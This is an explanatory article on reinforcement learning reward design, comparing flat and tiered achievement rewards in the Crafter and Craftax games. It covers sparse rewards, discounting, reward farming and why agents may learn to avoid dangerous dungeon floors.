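# Tiered achievement rewards in reinforcement learning: paying more for harder milestones in sparse-reward games

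## Milestones as rewards in sparse-reward games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it occasionally receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program to collect more reward. The reward rule therefore determines what the program learns to do, sometimes in ways nobody intended.

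Researchers often test these methods in games, many of which have a long list of achievements, from cutting down a first tree to forging iron tools. A designer can use a flat reward, which gives the learning program the same amount for every achievement, or a tiered achievement reward, which groups achievements by difficulty and gives more for those in harder groups. This choice can change which parts of a game the program learns to play.

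### A short game of Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modeled on Minecraft. Every game takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, lakes, mountains and caves. The player sees only the nine-by-seven patch of cells around it. It has at most nine health points and must eat, drink, sleep and contend with attacks from zombies and skeletons.

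The learning program is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step the agent picks one of 17 actions, such as moving left, going to sleep or placing a table. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, usually a neural network that turns the picture on the screen into a probability for each action. Training changes the policy. An episode is one play-through, which ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps.

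In an invented episode of Crafter, the agent collects wood at step 9. It gathers more wood, places a table at step 20, and makes a wood pickaxe beside the table at step 21. It uses the pickaxe to collect its first stone at step 32. Zombies then attack it, and it is dead by step 60. Crafter gives a reward of 1 for each of the four achievements and subtracts 0.1 for each of the nine health points lost, so the total reward is 4 − 0.9 = 3.1.

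Learning algorithms usually work with a discounted sum, the return, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₖ is the reward k steps from now, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The agent therefore gains by reaching rewards sooner. With the same γ, the four achievements in the invented episode are worth 0.91, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.72 at the start. If we assume for simplicity that all the lost health is lost at step 60, it is worth −0.49, and the return is 2.77.

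Many algorithms have the agent learn a value function, which estimates the return it can expect from any state of the game under its current policy. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) plots this estimate over an episode for an agent trained for ten billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a faster re-implementation of Crafter. The estimate started high and fell as the agent used up the available achievements. By step 300 the diamond was almost the only one left, and the estimate stayed very low until the agent found a diamond at step 610.

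### Why a prize for the diamond alone teaches almost nothing

A reward is sparse when it is zero for almost every state and action. The extreme case would be a version of Crafter that rewarded only mining a diamond. The agent would have to find its own route to that goal, and the route is long. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which is made from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wood pickaxe. *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) counts nine different kinds of item that a player must have had before the first diamond.

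Hafner measured how often an agent that picks actions at random completes each achievement along this route. For comparison, five practiced human players recorded 100 games.

| Achievement | Random actions | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 100% |
| Place table | 4.4% | 100% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 100% |
| Collect coal | 0.0% | 86% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 78% |
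| Collect iron | 0.0% | 53% |
| Place furnace | 0.0% | 32% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 26% |
| Collect diamond | 0.0% | 12% |

Under random play, most episodes that reach one milestone never reach the next. Fewer than one in five episodes with wood led to a table, and about one in fifteen of those led to a pickaxe. Seven milestones remain after that, ending with the diamond. If one in ten episodes made it from each milestone to the next, which is only a guess, random play would reach a diamond about once in three billion episodes.

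An untrained policy plays nearly at random, so under the diamond-only rule its return is zero in episode after episode. Training compares returns and makes the actions that led to higher ones more likely. An episode that ended one blow short of the diamond scores zero, as does one the player spent walking into a wall, so training does not favor the actions in the first over those in the second.

Long delays before the reward add to the problem. Park and colleagues' trained expert needed a median of 9 steps to get wood, 32 for stone, 111 for iron and 712 for a diamond. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 712 steps away is discounted to about 0.0008, so even an agent that has found a diamond once by chance learns very little directly from it about what to do in the first steps. In Minecraft itself, getting a diamond requires eleven kinds of item first, and the corresponding median is 23,975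 steps.

### Paying for milestones, once each

The usual remedy is to pay for events along the way. Zhou and Garg (2023), in *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward*, give this type of game a general definition. An achievement-based environment has a finite set of achievements, and the agent earns a reward only when it completes one of them for the first time in an episode. If gₜ is the achievement that the agent completes at step t, the reward is

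rₜ = 1 if gₜ exists and differs from every earlier g in the episode, and rₜ = 0 otherwise.

Zhou and Garg argue that listing achievements can be easier than designing a reward by hand for each kind of behavior, and that the agent can learn on its own how the achievements depend on one another.

The words "for the first time" do a good deal of work in this definition. Without them an agent can farm, which means repeating one easy event for as long as it pays. Murphy's example is a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball over and over instead of trying to win. (Adding rewards of this kind is known as reward shaping, and only a special form of it, potential-based shaping, guarantees that the best policies stay the same.)

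Park and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in Crafter. They gave one of their agents an extra reward of 0.1 for each item it gained, with no limit on repeats. A player can put down a stone and mine it again in two steps, so repeating this for a full episode of 10,000 steps would earn about 500, compared with 22 for all 22 of Crafter's achievements. Park and colleagues closed the loophole with a penalty of 0.1 for every item the agent puts down. They did not penalize crafting, and the item reward still encouraged repeated crafting. A model that learned by imitating this agent re-made tools it had already made 39.5 times per episode, compared with 7.6 times for a model that imitated an agent without the item reward.

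The once-per-episode rule removes the incentive to repeat an achievement, since collecting a second stone earns no reward. However, the same action in the same place now earns 1 the first time and 0 afterward, so the reward depends on the history of the episode as well as the current state of the map. Zhou and Garg address this in theory by adding to the state a record of which achievements the agent has already completed. With 22 achievements, this record has 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible values, although the prerequisites rule out many of them. Crafter's rules do not allow the agent to read its achievement counts, but the screen shows the tools and materials the player carries, which reveals part of the record.

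The rule also resets with each episode, so although an agent cannot collect the same easy milestone twice in one game, it can collect the same few in every game and never go further.

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, made the fullest early case for rewards of this kind. Neural MMO is a simulated world, on the model of massively multiplayer online games, that holds up to 1,024 agents at once. One of its two ready-made reward functions is an achievement system. An agent might earn a small reward for its first piece of armor, a medium one for defeating three other players, and a large one for crossing the entire map. Suarez and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring this to traditional reward shaping:

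- Agents cannot farm it, because each task pays only once per episode.
- For the same reason, the outcome should depend less on the exact number of points that each task carries.
- A high score more or less guarantees complex behavior, because the designers chose the tasks for their difficulty.

The argument against farming follows from the rule. The other two arguments are weaker. Suarez and colleagues did not test whether the exact points matter. They trained their baseline agents on a different reward, −1 for dying and 0 otherwise, and used the achievement score only to measure the result. A very high score does require complex behavior, but a middling score can come entirely from easy milestones, and the point values determine how much of the total those milestones make up.

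Rewards can still be sparse on some tasks even with milestones. A later version of Neural MMO gives small rewards for progress on a task as well as for finishing it. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team found these rewards frequent enough for easy tasks, such as eating. On harder tasks, such as owning particular items, the rewards remained sparse and the team's agents struggled to make any progress.

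### Crafter's reward and what agents have done with it

Crafter gives the agent +1 the first time it unlocks each of the 22 achievements in an episode, −0.1 for every health point it loses and +0.1 for every health point it regains. Dying carries no penalty beyond the one for lost health. Since the player has at most nine health points, changes in health can lower the episode's total by at most 0.9, which is less than the reward for one achievement. Rounding the undiscounted sum up to a whole number therefore gives the number of achievements unlocked. In the invented episode above, 3.1 rounds up to 4.

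Most experiments with these rewards use proximal policy optimization (PPO). This algorithm runs the current policy in the game for a while, then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the value function predicted and less likely if they turned out worse. It removes the benefit of shifting these probabilities beyond a set limit in any one update, to keep a short run of good or bad luck from ruining the policy.

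Intrinsic reward is another way to cope with sparse reward. The learning algorithm adds its own reward for novelty, for example when the agent tries something it has rarely tried before. This gives the agent something to learn from where the game gives no reward.

Hafner tested novelty rewards and milestone rewards on Crafter, training each agent for one million steps. The agent with a novelty reward and no reward from the game placed a table in 16.7% of its episodes, made a wood pickaxe in 2.5% and collected stone in 0.6%. PPO, trained on Crafter's own milestone reward, did so in 66.1%, 21.1% and 3.0% of episodes, respectively. Milestone rewards thus helped PPO get several milestones further along the chain than random play ever did. PPO still did not complete the chain, and neither it nor the other two algorithms that Hafner trained on this reward ever collected iron.

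More training has since raised that limit considerably. PPO's average return in 2021 was 4.2. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026), PPO averages 11.9 after five million steps on Craftax-Classic, with the same rewards. Park and colleagues' expert agents averaged about 21 out of a possible 22. They trained for ten billion steps, read the game state directly rather than from the screen, and received an added penalty for dying. Agents can therefore learn nearly everything in Crafter from a flat reward, given enough experience and some help.

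### Equal pay for unequal milestones

Crafter gives a reward of 1 for collecting a sapling, which random play achieves in half of all episodes, and the same reward for a diamond, which the human experts found in 12 of 100 games. Zhou and Garg remark that identical rewards can be confusing because the agent can't tell from them which achievement it has just unlocked. Hafner raised the more practical concern that an agent with limited capacity may earn its reward by mastering the easy tasks and ignoring the hard ones.

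Hafner's results include a mild case of this. Rainbow, another algorithm in the comparison, had a higher average return than PPO, 5.0 against 4.2, although it made a wood pickaxe in only 4.8% of its episodes. It collected and planted saplings in nearly all of its episodes, while PPO did so in about two thirds, and it killed far more zombies. The gap in return is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it does not prove much about the two algorithms, but the example shows how an agent under a flat reward can make up for missing tools by collecting and planting saplings.

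Other designers have given larger rewards for harder milestones. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents in Minecraft work toward an iron pickaxe through twelve kinds of event, each with its own reward and a cap on how often it can be earned per episode. A log earns 1 point, a stone pickaxe 20 and the iron pickaxe 30, out of a total of 140. The iron pickaxe is therefore worth about a fifth of the total, compared with a twelfth if all twelve events gave equal, one-time rewards. Craftax, the larger successor to Crafter, gives 1 to 8 points per achievement, depending on difficulty. If Suarez and colleagues were right that the once-per-episode rule makes the exact points matter less, much of this care in choosing values is unnecessary.

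## Flat and tiered achievement rewards compared

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried equal rewards in *Craftax* before abandoning them, so their experience bears on whether the exact points matter. They wanted a harder game because PPO could reach 90% of the maximum return in Craftax-Classic within an hour on a single graphics processor.

### Eight floors below the overworld

Craftax keeps many of Crafter's rules but adds eight underground floors. The player starts in the overworld, which is much like Crafter's map. Below it are a dungeon, the Gnomish Mines, sewers, vaults, the Troll Mines, a fire realm, an ice realm and finally a graveyard, where the player must defeat a boss called the necromancer. The game has 19 kinds of creature, compared with three in Crafter, and 43 actions instead of 17. An episode can last 100,000 steps.

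In the game described in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), each episode starts with a new 48-by-48 grid for every floor. The player starts at the center of the overworld with nine health points and no equipment, and sees only the nine-by-eleven area around it. Several underground floors are dark except around the arrival point, near lava and wherever the player has put a torch.

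Ladders connect the floors. In the Craftax-based game described in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), the player must stand on a ladder to go up or down. Going down also requires having killed a set number of monsters on the current floor. According to *SCALAR* (2026), the way from the dungeon to the Gnomish Mines opens after the player kills eight orcs.

The game is hard for people too. One of its designers, who knew the mechanics well and had unlimited time to think before each action, played for about five hours before completing every achievement in a single run.

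### Why the designers dropped equal rewards

In early experiments, Matthews and colleagues gave the agent +1 for every achievement. They report that this did not give it enough incentive to explore the dungeons. Monsters usually killed the agent soon after it entered, so it learned to stay away. To encourage progress on harder tasks, they sorted the achievements into four tiers, with rewards of 1 for Basic, 3 for Intermediate, 5 for Advanced and 8 for Very Advanced.

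The game's damage values make the early deaths plausible. A zombie in the overworld does 2 points of damage per hit, so a player with nine health points and no armor can survive four hits. An orc in the dungeon does 3 points per hit, so the same player dies on the third.

This experience counts against Suarez and colleagues' argument that the once-per-episode rule makes the exact points less important, because Craftax had that rule from the start and the agents still avoided most of the game. However, the evidence is thin, since Matthews and colleagues describe the early experiments in a single sentence and don't report the algorithm, the number of runs or how often agents went down the ladder. They also don't explain why they chose 1, 3, 5 and 8.

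### The two schemes in symbols

Both schemes fit one formula. Let xᵢ be 1 if the agent completes achievement i at least once in an episode, and 0 if it does not. Let wᵢ be the reward for that achievement. The undiscounted total for the episode is

R = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + 0.1 (h_end − h_start)

where Σᵢ means the sum over all achievements and h is the player's health. The health terms are the same as in Crafter. Losses and recoveries during the episode cancel out, which leaves only the difference between the final and the starting health.

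A flat reward gives every achievement i a weight wᵢ of 1. A tiered reward sets wᵢ to the weight of the achievement's tier, which in Craftax is 1, 3, 5 or 8. With discounting, an achievement first completed at step tᵢ adds wᵢγ^tᵢ to the return instead of wᵢ.

Training adjusts the policy to increase its average total reward over many episodes. If the agent completes achievement i in a fraction pᵢ of episodes, the achievements contribute Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ to this average. The weight wᵢ therefore determines how much a given increase in pᵢ raises the average.

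Hafner gives the example that collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of 0% is a meaningful improvement, whereas collecting wood in 95% instead of 90% is not. Under a flat reward of 1 per milestone, the diamond improvement adds 0.01 to the average total reward, while the wood improvement adds 0.05, five times as much. If the diamond were worth 8 and wood still 1, the diamond improvement would add 0.08, more than the wood improvement.

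Crafter deals with this problem in its score, which researchers use to compare agents, and not in its reward. The score is

S = exp( (1/N) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

where sᵢ is the success rate on achievement i in percent and N is 22. The logarithm makes gains from a low starting point count for more. Going from 0% to 1% on diamonds raises the sum by 0.69, while going from 90% to 95% on wood raises it by 0.05. The agent itself still trains on the flat reward, so the score affects how researchers rank agents but not what the agents learn.

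Craftax has no separate score of this kind. Matthews and colleagues compare agents by their reward, so the tier weights affect both training and ranking. Suppose one agent completes all 25 Basic achievements and nothing else. Another completes only 15 of them but also earns four Intermediate achievements by entering the dungeon, opening a chest and defeating both kinds of orc. Leaving health aside, the first agent leads by 25 to 19 under a flat reward, but the second leads by 27 to 25 under the tiered one.

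### Where the 226 points come from

The full list of achievements in Matthews and colleagues' appendix gives the following totals.

| Tier | Achievements | Reward for each | Total | Share under flat reward | Share under tiered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25 | 1 | 25 | 37% | 11% |
| Intermediate | 18 | 3 | 54 | 27% | 24% |
| Advanced | 15 | 5 | 75 | 22% | 33% |
| Very Advanced | 9 | 8 | 72 | 13% | 32% |
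| All | 67 | | 226 | | |

Matthews and colleagues count 65 achievements in the main text, but their list has 67. The list is probably right, because its rewards add up to 226, the maximum they use when reporting results. The Craftax project page gives the same maximum, and *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) gives it for each player in a multiplayer version that keeps the original rules. The last two entries, defeating a knight and defeating an archer, are listed well after the other monsters, so perhaps the designers added them late and forgot to update the text. Without those two, the maximum would be 216.

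EnvPool's *Craftax* documents a C++ rewrite of the game whose rewards exactly match the original's in tests.

Tiering shifts most of the available reward toward the harder achievements. An agent that completed every Basic achievement and no others would get 37% of the maximum under a flat reward, but only 11% under a tiered one. The two hardest tiers' combined share of the maximum rises from 36% to 65%.

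The Intermediate tier, which includes entering the dungeon, loses a little of its share of the total reward because its achievements earn 3 each, while the average over all 67 is about 3.4. The tiers still don't make the dungeon less attractive to a beginner. For an agent that can so far complete only Basic achievements, the reward for entering the dungeon has tripled relative to the rewards it can already earn. The large rewards deeper in the dungeon don't affect the agent until it reaches them.

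### The tiers mostly follow depth

Each underground floor has three achievements closely tied to it, all in the same tier. On the first seven floors, these are entering the floor and defeating each of its two kinds of enemy. In the graveyard, they are entering it, damaging the necromancer and defeating the necromancer.

| Floor | Enemies, with damage per hit before armor | Reward for each of the three achievements |
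|---|---|---|
| 1. Dungeon | Orc soldier 3, orc mage 3 | 3 |
| 2. Gnomish Mines | Gnome warrior 4, gnome archer 2 | 3 |
| 3. Sewers | Lizard 5, kobold 4 | 5 |
| 4. Vaults | Knight 6, archer 4 | 5 |
| 5. Troll Mines | Troll 8, deep thing 10 | 5 |
| 6. Fire realm | Pig man 8, fire elemental 8 | 8 |
| 7. Ice realm | Frost troll 9, ice elemental 8 | 8 |
| 8. Graveyard | Waves of all earlier enemies, then the necromancer | 8 |

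These 24 achievements are worth 135 points, or 60% of the maximum, compared with 36% under a flat reward. All the achievements in the Very Advanced tier come from the three deepest floors.

The danger also grows with depth, though it doesn't match the tiers exactly. The deep thing does the most damage per hit, and defeating it earns a reward of 5. But pig men and the other enemies in the fire and ice realms block at least 90% of ordinary damage, so the player has little chance of killing them without magic or an enchanted weapon.

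Outside these 24 achievements, the link between tier and depth is looser. Learning to cast a fireball earns 5, although the player learns it from a book in a dungeon chest. Enchanting a sword also earns 5 and requires a gemstone and mana, the game's magical energy. Making iron armor or a diamond pickaxe earns 3, and a player could in principle do both without leaving the overworld, where iron and diamonds occur as they do in Crafter. In these cases the tier reflects the floor the player has reached less than the equipment or skill it needs.

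Craftax's Basic tier contains all 22 of Crafter's achievements, plus making an arrow, making a torch and placing a torch. Collecting a diamond therefore still gives a reward of 1, the same as collecting the first piece of wood, while entering the first dungeon floor gives 3. Craftax keeps Crafter's flat reward for nearly everything an agent does in the overworld, and the two schemes differ mostly on the floors below.

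### What the weights change

The tier weights change how much achievements are worth relative to each other. An agent that gives up two Basic achievements to complete one Very Advanced achievement loses a point under the flat reward but gains six under the tiered one. Which policy is best depends only on the ratios between rewards. Doubling every achievement reward and the health terms would double every policy's return and leave the ranking of policies unchanged, although some learning algorithms might need different settings.

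The health terms are identical in both schemes, but they matter less when the achievement reward is larger. Losing all nine starting health points subtracts 0.9 from the total reward. That almost cancels the flat scheme's reward of 1 for entering the dungeon, but it is less than a third of the tiered scheme's reward of 3.

Unequal rewards also make it a little easier for the agent to tell which achievement it just completed, which was Zhou and Garg's concern. A reward of 8 narrows the possibilities to nine achievements, but a reward of 1 still leaves 25, and those are the ones a new agent encounters first.

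Tiered rewards, however, make the total harder for researchers to interpret. In Crafter, rounding the total up gives the number of achievements completed. In Craftax, 30 points from achievements could come from 24 Basic and two Intermediate ones, or from 15 Basic and five Intermediate ones. Matthews and colleagues therefore also report success rates for each tier and each achievement.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) breaks down the total in another way. Its game, ALEM, combines Craftax-like achievements with 27 new ones for teamwork, and the paper reports the two groups separately. On the hardest setting, a team of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for Craftax-like achievements and 4.2% for teamwork, a difference that the combined figure of 8.6% would have hidden.

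### What stays the same

Tiers change the size of achievement rewards without making them more frequent. If the same episode were scored under both schemes, the agent would receive these rewards at the same steps. Each achievement still earns a reward at most once per episode.

The stretches without reward therefore stay as long as before. The player has to kill eight orcs to open the ladder to the Gnomish Mines. The first soldier and the first mage earn 3 points each instead of 1, but at least six of the eight kills still earn nothing.

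A larger weight also doesn't help an agent learn an achievement it never completes. An achievement with pᵢ = 0 adds nothing to the average total, whether its weight is 1 or 8. The agent first has to reach the milestone at least occasionally, by chance or through something like an intrinsic reward. After that, the larger weight makes each success count for more in training.

Delay also limits the effect. For PPO on Craftax, Matthews and colleagues tried discount factors between 0.98 and 0.9995 and settled on 0.99. At that value, a reward of 3 about 109 steps away is worth as much as an immediate reward of 1, as is a reward of 5 about 160 steps away or a reward of 8 about 207 steps away. Successful runs of Craftax typically take tens of thousands of steps, so at the start of an episode even the 8 points for defeating the necromancer are worth practically nothing. They affect the agent's choices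 only in the last few hundred steps before it wins the fight.

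## Why equal rewards can teach an agent to avoid danger

The early deaths that Matthews and colleagues report do not fully explain why agents on a flat reward avoided the dungeons. Craftax has no penalty for dying beyond the health the agent loses, so a short, fatal visit to the dungeon is a bad choice only if the agent would have earned more reward by staying in the overworld.

### When going down pays

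Let S be the return the agent can still expect if it stays in the overworld. Let m be the number of dungeon achievements it can expect to complete before it dies there, w the reward for each, and c the cost of the health it loses. Going down is the better choice when

wm − c > S

Suppose the agent stands on the ladder with full health, goes down, and dies before it achieves anything else. Arriving in the dungeon is an achievement, so m = 1. The agent loses nine health points at 0.1 each, so c = 0.9. Under a flat reward, the visit is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so going down is better only if S is below 0.1. With a reward of 3, the visit is worth 2.1, so going down is better if S is below 2.1. An agent that could still expect 2 points in the overworld should therefore stay there under the flat reward and go down under the tiered one. These numbers are illustrative, since Matthews and colleagues give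 no values for m, c or S.

Rearranging the inequality gives the number of dungeon achievements the agent must expect before a visit pays, which is m > (S + c)/w. For a visit that costs all nine health points, the thresholds are:

| Return expected in the overworld (S) | Achievements needed, reward of 1 | Achievements needed, reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
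| 5 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 3.6 |

A skilled player can complete at least seven achievements on the first dungeon floor: entering it, killing an orc soldier and an orc mage, opening a chest, finding a bow, firing it and eating a snail. When S is 5, such a player gains by going down under either scheme, while a beginner that dies on arrival loses under both. The schemes give different results for agents in between, which can complete two to five achievements before they die.

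The inequality leaves out three factors that favor going down. An agent with only two health points left can lose at most 0.2, so it has less reason to stay away. Ladders work in both directions, so an agent that survives can climb back up and collect the rest of S. If it survives with probability q, the condition becomes wm − c > (1 − q)S. With S = 2 and an even chance of survival, the visit must earn a net 1 point instead of 2. The agent also gains an experience point on reaching each new floor and can spend it on strength, which raises its health and the damage it does. Added strength earns no reward directly but makes later achievements easier.

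### Finishing the safe tasks first

The main objection to this argument is that the agent could complete everything it can in the overworld before entering the dungeon. Each achievement gives its reward only once, so S shrinks as the agent completes them, and when S is near zero even a gain of 0.1 is worth having. By this reasoning, a flat reward should lead agents to delay entering the dungeon rather than avoid it altogether.

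A small example supports the objection. Suppose an agent on the ladder has two overworld achievements left, 10 and 20 steps away, and could be back at the ladder by step 40. With γ = 0.99, it has three plans:

| Plan | Return, flat reward | Return, tiered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go down now and die on arrival | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| Complete both achievements and stay up | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Complete both, then go down and die on arrival | 1.79 | 3.13 |

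The last plan is the best under both schemes. Equal rewards do not make avoidance the best policy in Craftax, because a perfect player must visit every floor to complete all 67 achievements.

A well-trained agent can reach the point where S is near zero, as Naderi and colleagues' agent did when it nearly ran out of achievements by step 300 of the episode described earlier. Craftax-Classic has no dungeons, but the median episode lasted 632 steps, which would leave plenty of time to visit one.

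The drop in the value function's estimate depended partly on what the agent was carrying. Naderi and colleagues took two observations from each of 10,000 episodes, one a fifth of the way through and the other four fifths of the way through. They then swapped the two inventories and changed nothing else. In 89% of episodes, the later inventory lowered the predicted return in both scenes. An agent with such a value function could in principle learn to go down the ladder only when it already carries most of the tools.

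However, this agent had trained for ten billion steps. Naderi and colleagues also report its success rate on each achievement earlier in training, and the sum of these rates at each stage is the average number of achievements per episode.

| Training steps | Average achievements per episode, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| 131,000 | 2.1 |
| 983,000 | 5.0 |
| 10 million | 12.0 |
| 100 million | 17.3 |
| 1 billion | 19.1 |
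| 10 billion | 20.3 |

If an agent in the full game improves in a similar way, its expected overworld return at the start of an episode more than doubles between one million and ten million training steps. It then needs more dungeon achievements to make an early visit worthwhile, so an agent that keeps dying on arrival falls further short as it gets better at everything else.

The objection still applies late in an episode, even to a beginner that has already done the few things it knows how to do. But the agent must learn to treat the ladder differently late in the episode than early on, and it has to learn this from a gain of 0.1 under the flat reward, compared with 2.1 under the tiered reward. A gain of 0.1 equals the reward for recovering one health point, so ordinary variation between episodes can easily hide it.

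Agents trained on tiered rewards don't seem to finish the safe tasks first either. Matthews and colleagues report that their agents killed fewer zombies as training went on, and that the drop was largest for the agent that entered the dungeon most often. Zombies live only in the overworld, and the researchers conclude that the stronger agents were giving up achievements there for more valuable ones underground.

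A flat reward therefore doesn't explain avoidance by itself. Agents may reach the ladder while they have a lot of reward left to earn above it, discounting may make the dungeon's rewards too small to matter, or agents may stop trying the dungeon before they learn how much reward it offers.

### How much delay a larger reward offsets

A reward of w that arrives after k steps is worth as much as an immediate reward of 1 when wγᵏ = 1. Solving for k gives

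k = ln w / (−ln γ)

For a reward of 3 and γ = 0.99, this is 1.0986/0.01005, or the 109 steps mentioned earlier. The table shows the offset for each discount factor that Matthews and colleagues tried.

| Discount factor | Reward of 3 | Reward of 5 | Reward of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 54 steps | 80 steps | 103 steps |
| 0.99 (chosen) | 109 steps | 160 steps | 207 steps |
| 0.995 | 219 steps | 321 steps | 415 steps |
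| 0.999 | 1,098 steps | 1,609 steps | 2,078 steps |
| 0.9995 | 2,197 steps | 3,218 steps | 4,158 steps |

The delay before reaching the first dungeon floor can be short. The player starts in the center of a 48-by-48 map, so on open ground no cell is more than about 48 moves away. At that distance, reaching the dungeon is still worth 0.62 under the flat reward and 1.85 under the tiered one. But the agent first has to find the ladder, and if that takes 109 steps, the values fall to 0.33 and 1.

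Discounting has a stronger effect on an agent that leaves the dungeon until last. If the agent enters at step 300 and dies on arrival, the flat reward's gain of 0.1 is worth 0.005 at the start of the episode, compared with 0.10 for the tiered gain of 2.1. Under the flat reward, the agent therefore has almost no incentive to prepare early, for instance by collecting iron for armor.

But discounting also shrinks rewards in the overworld. If an agent stands on the ladder and its only remaining overworld achievement is 230 steps away, that achievement is worth slightly less than 0.1, so even under a flat reward the agent does better by going down at once. Discounting favors nearby rewards, which may be in the dungeon. It therefore better explains why agents neglect the deepest floors than why they avoid the first.

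### The learning trap

A gamble that gives a reward of −1 nine times in ten and +20 one time in ten is worth taking, because its average reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 20 = 1.1. But a learner that gives up after three losses in a row has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of abandoning it after the first three tries. If it does, it keeps estimating the gamble at −1, because it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Waiting for more losses before giving up helps only slowly, since 35% of learners would lose their first ten tries and 12% would lose their first twenty.

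A learner that repeats what has worked will retry an option it overestimates and discover the mistake, but it will avoid an option it underestimates, so that mistake remains. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and showed that it biases learning against risky and unfamiliar options, even when the learner has no dislike of risk. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes the learner persist longer with bad options.

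The learner does not even have to give up completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that tries an option k times, then tries it h more times if the average so far is positive and only l more times if it is negative. The payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The learner's final average is then, on average,

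−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

With k = 2, h = 10, l = 1 and σ = 1, this is −0.141, although the true mean is zero, and 59% of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because later tries dilute good luck more than bad luck. If a learner's first two tries average +1, it takes ten more, which on average bring its estimate down to 1/6. If they average −1, it takes only one more, and its estimate recovers on average only to −2/3. Setting l to 0, so that an unlucky learner quits for good, increases the bias to −0.235. The bias also grows with σ, so it is worst for options with widely varying outcomes. It disappears if the learner keeps sampling for long enough.

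In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) found the same bias in ε-greedy, a simple algorithm that usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and occasionally picks one at random. The algorithm chose between a lever that always gives a reward of 0 and another that gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both levers have the same mean, but the probability of picking the safe one approaches 1 as training continues and random choices become rarer. In a simulation where the risky option had a mean of 0.1 and the safe one gave 0, the algorithm still favored the safe option for a long time. That 0.1 difference happens to equal the flat scheme's gain from a fatal visit once S has reached zero.

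Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections. One gives more weight to outcomes of actions the algorithm was unlikely to choose. The other adds a bonus to each action's estimate, and the bonus is larger the less often the algorithm has tried that action. This bonus works much like an intrinsic reward for novelty.

Craftax agents usually train with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and does not keep an average reward for each one. A related algorithm, natural policy gradient, can also get stuck. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves that when one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, natural policy gradient can end up pulling the worse lever forever. Whether this can happen depends on the baseline, an amount that the algorithm subtracts from each reward before it updates the policy. If the baseline is too low, even a reward of 0 counts as better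 than expected, and each pull of the worse lever makes the algorithm more likely to pull it again.

A suitable baseline can remove this risk. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy if its baseline is the value function, because the policy then settles on particular actions less quickly. PPO also compares outcomes with a value function, but it has to learn that function during training, and the proof covers a much simpler setting than Craftax. The proof therefore does not rule out a long period of avoidance.

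PPO's settings suggest how quickly an agent could learn avoidance. In Matthews and colleagues' experiments, the training objective gave no further benefit for changing an action's probability by more than 20% per update. An untrained policy picks each of the 43 actions about 2.3% of the time. If every update lowered the probability of going down the ladder by a full 20%, that probability would fall to about 0.25% after ten updates and 0.03% after twenty. Twenty updates take about 1.3 million of the billion steps in a full training run. Matthews and colleagues also give the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random, which may slow the decline.

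The gamble's odds never change, but an agent gets better at fighting orcs by fighting them. A beginner's low estimate of the dungeon can therefore be accurate for its current skill but far too low for the skill it could reach with practice. If an agent can expect 2 points in the overworld, a dungeon visit that ends on arrival leaves it 1.9 points worse off under a flat reward. It would have to reach about three achievements per visit before visiting the dungeon became worthwhile, and PPO will usually make visits rarer long before then. With a reward of 3, the same visit leaves the agent 0.1 points better off, so training makes visits more likely and the agent gets more practice.

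### Agents that gave up early in other games

Researchers saw this kind of behavior well before Craftax. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), the Atari game Pitfall!, set in a jungle full of hazards, has only 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms, while many actions bring small losses. Standard algorithms learned to stand still or to move back and forth near the start. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the same problem in Pitfall! and Tennis, where random play loses points more often than it gains them, so staying put is the best policy in the short term.

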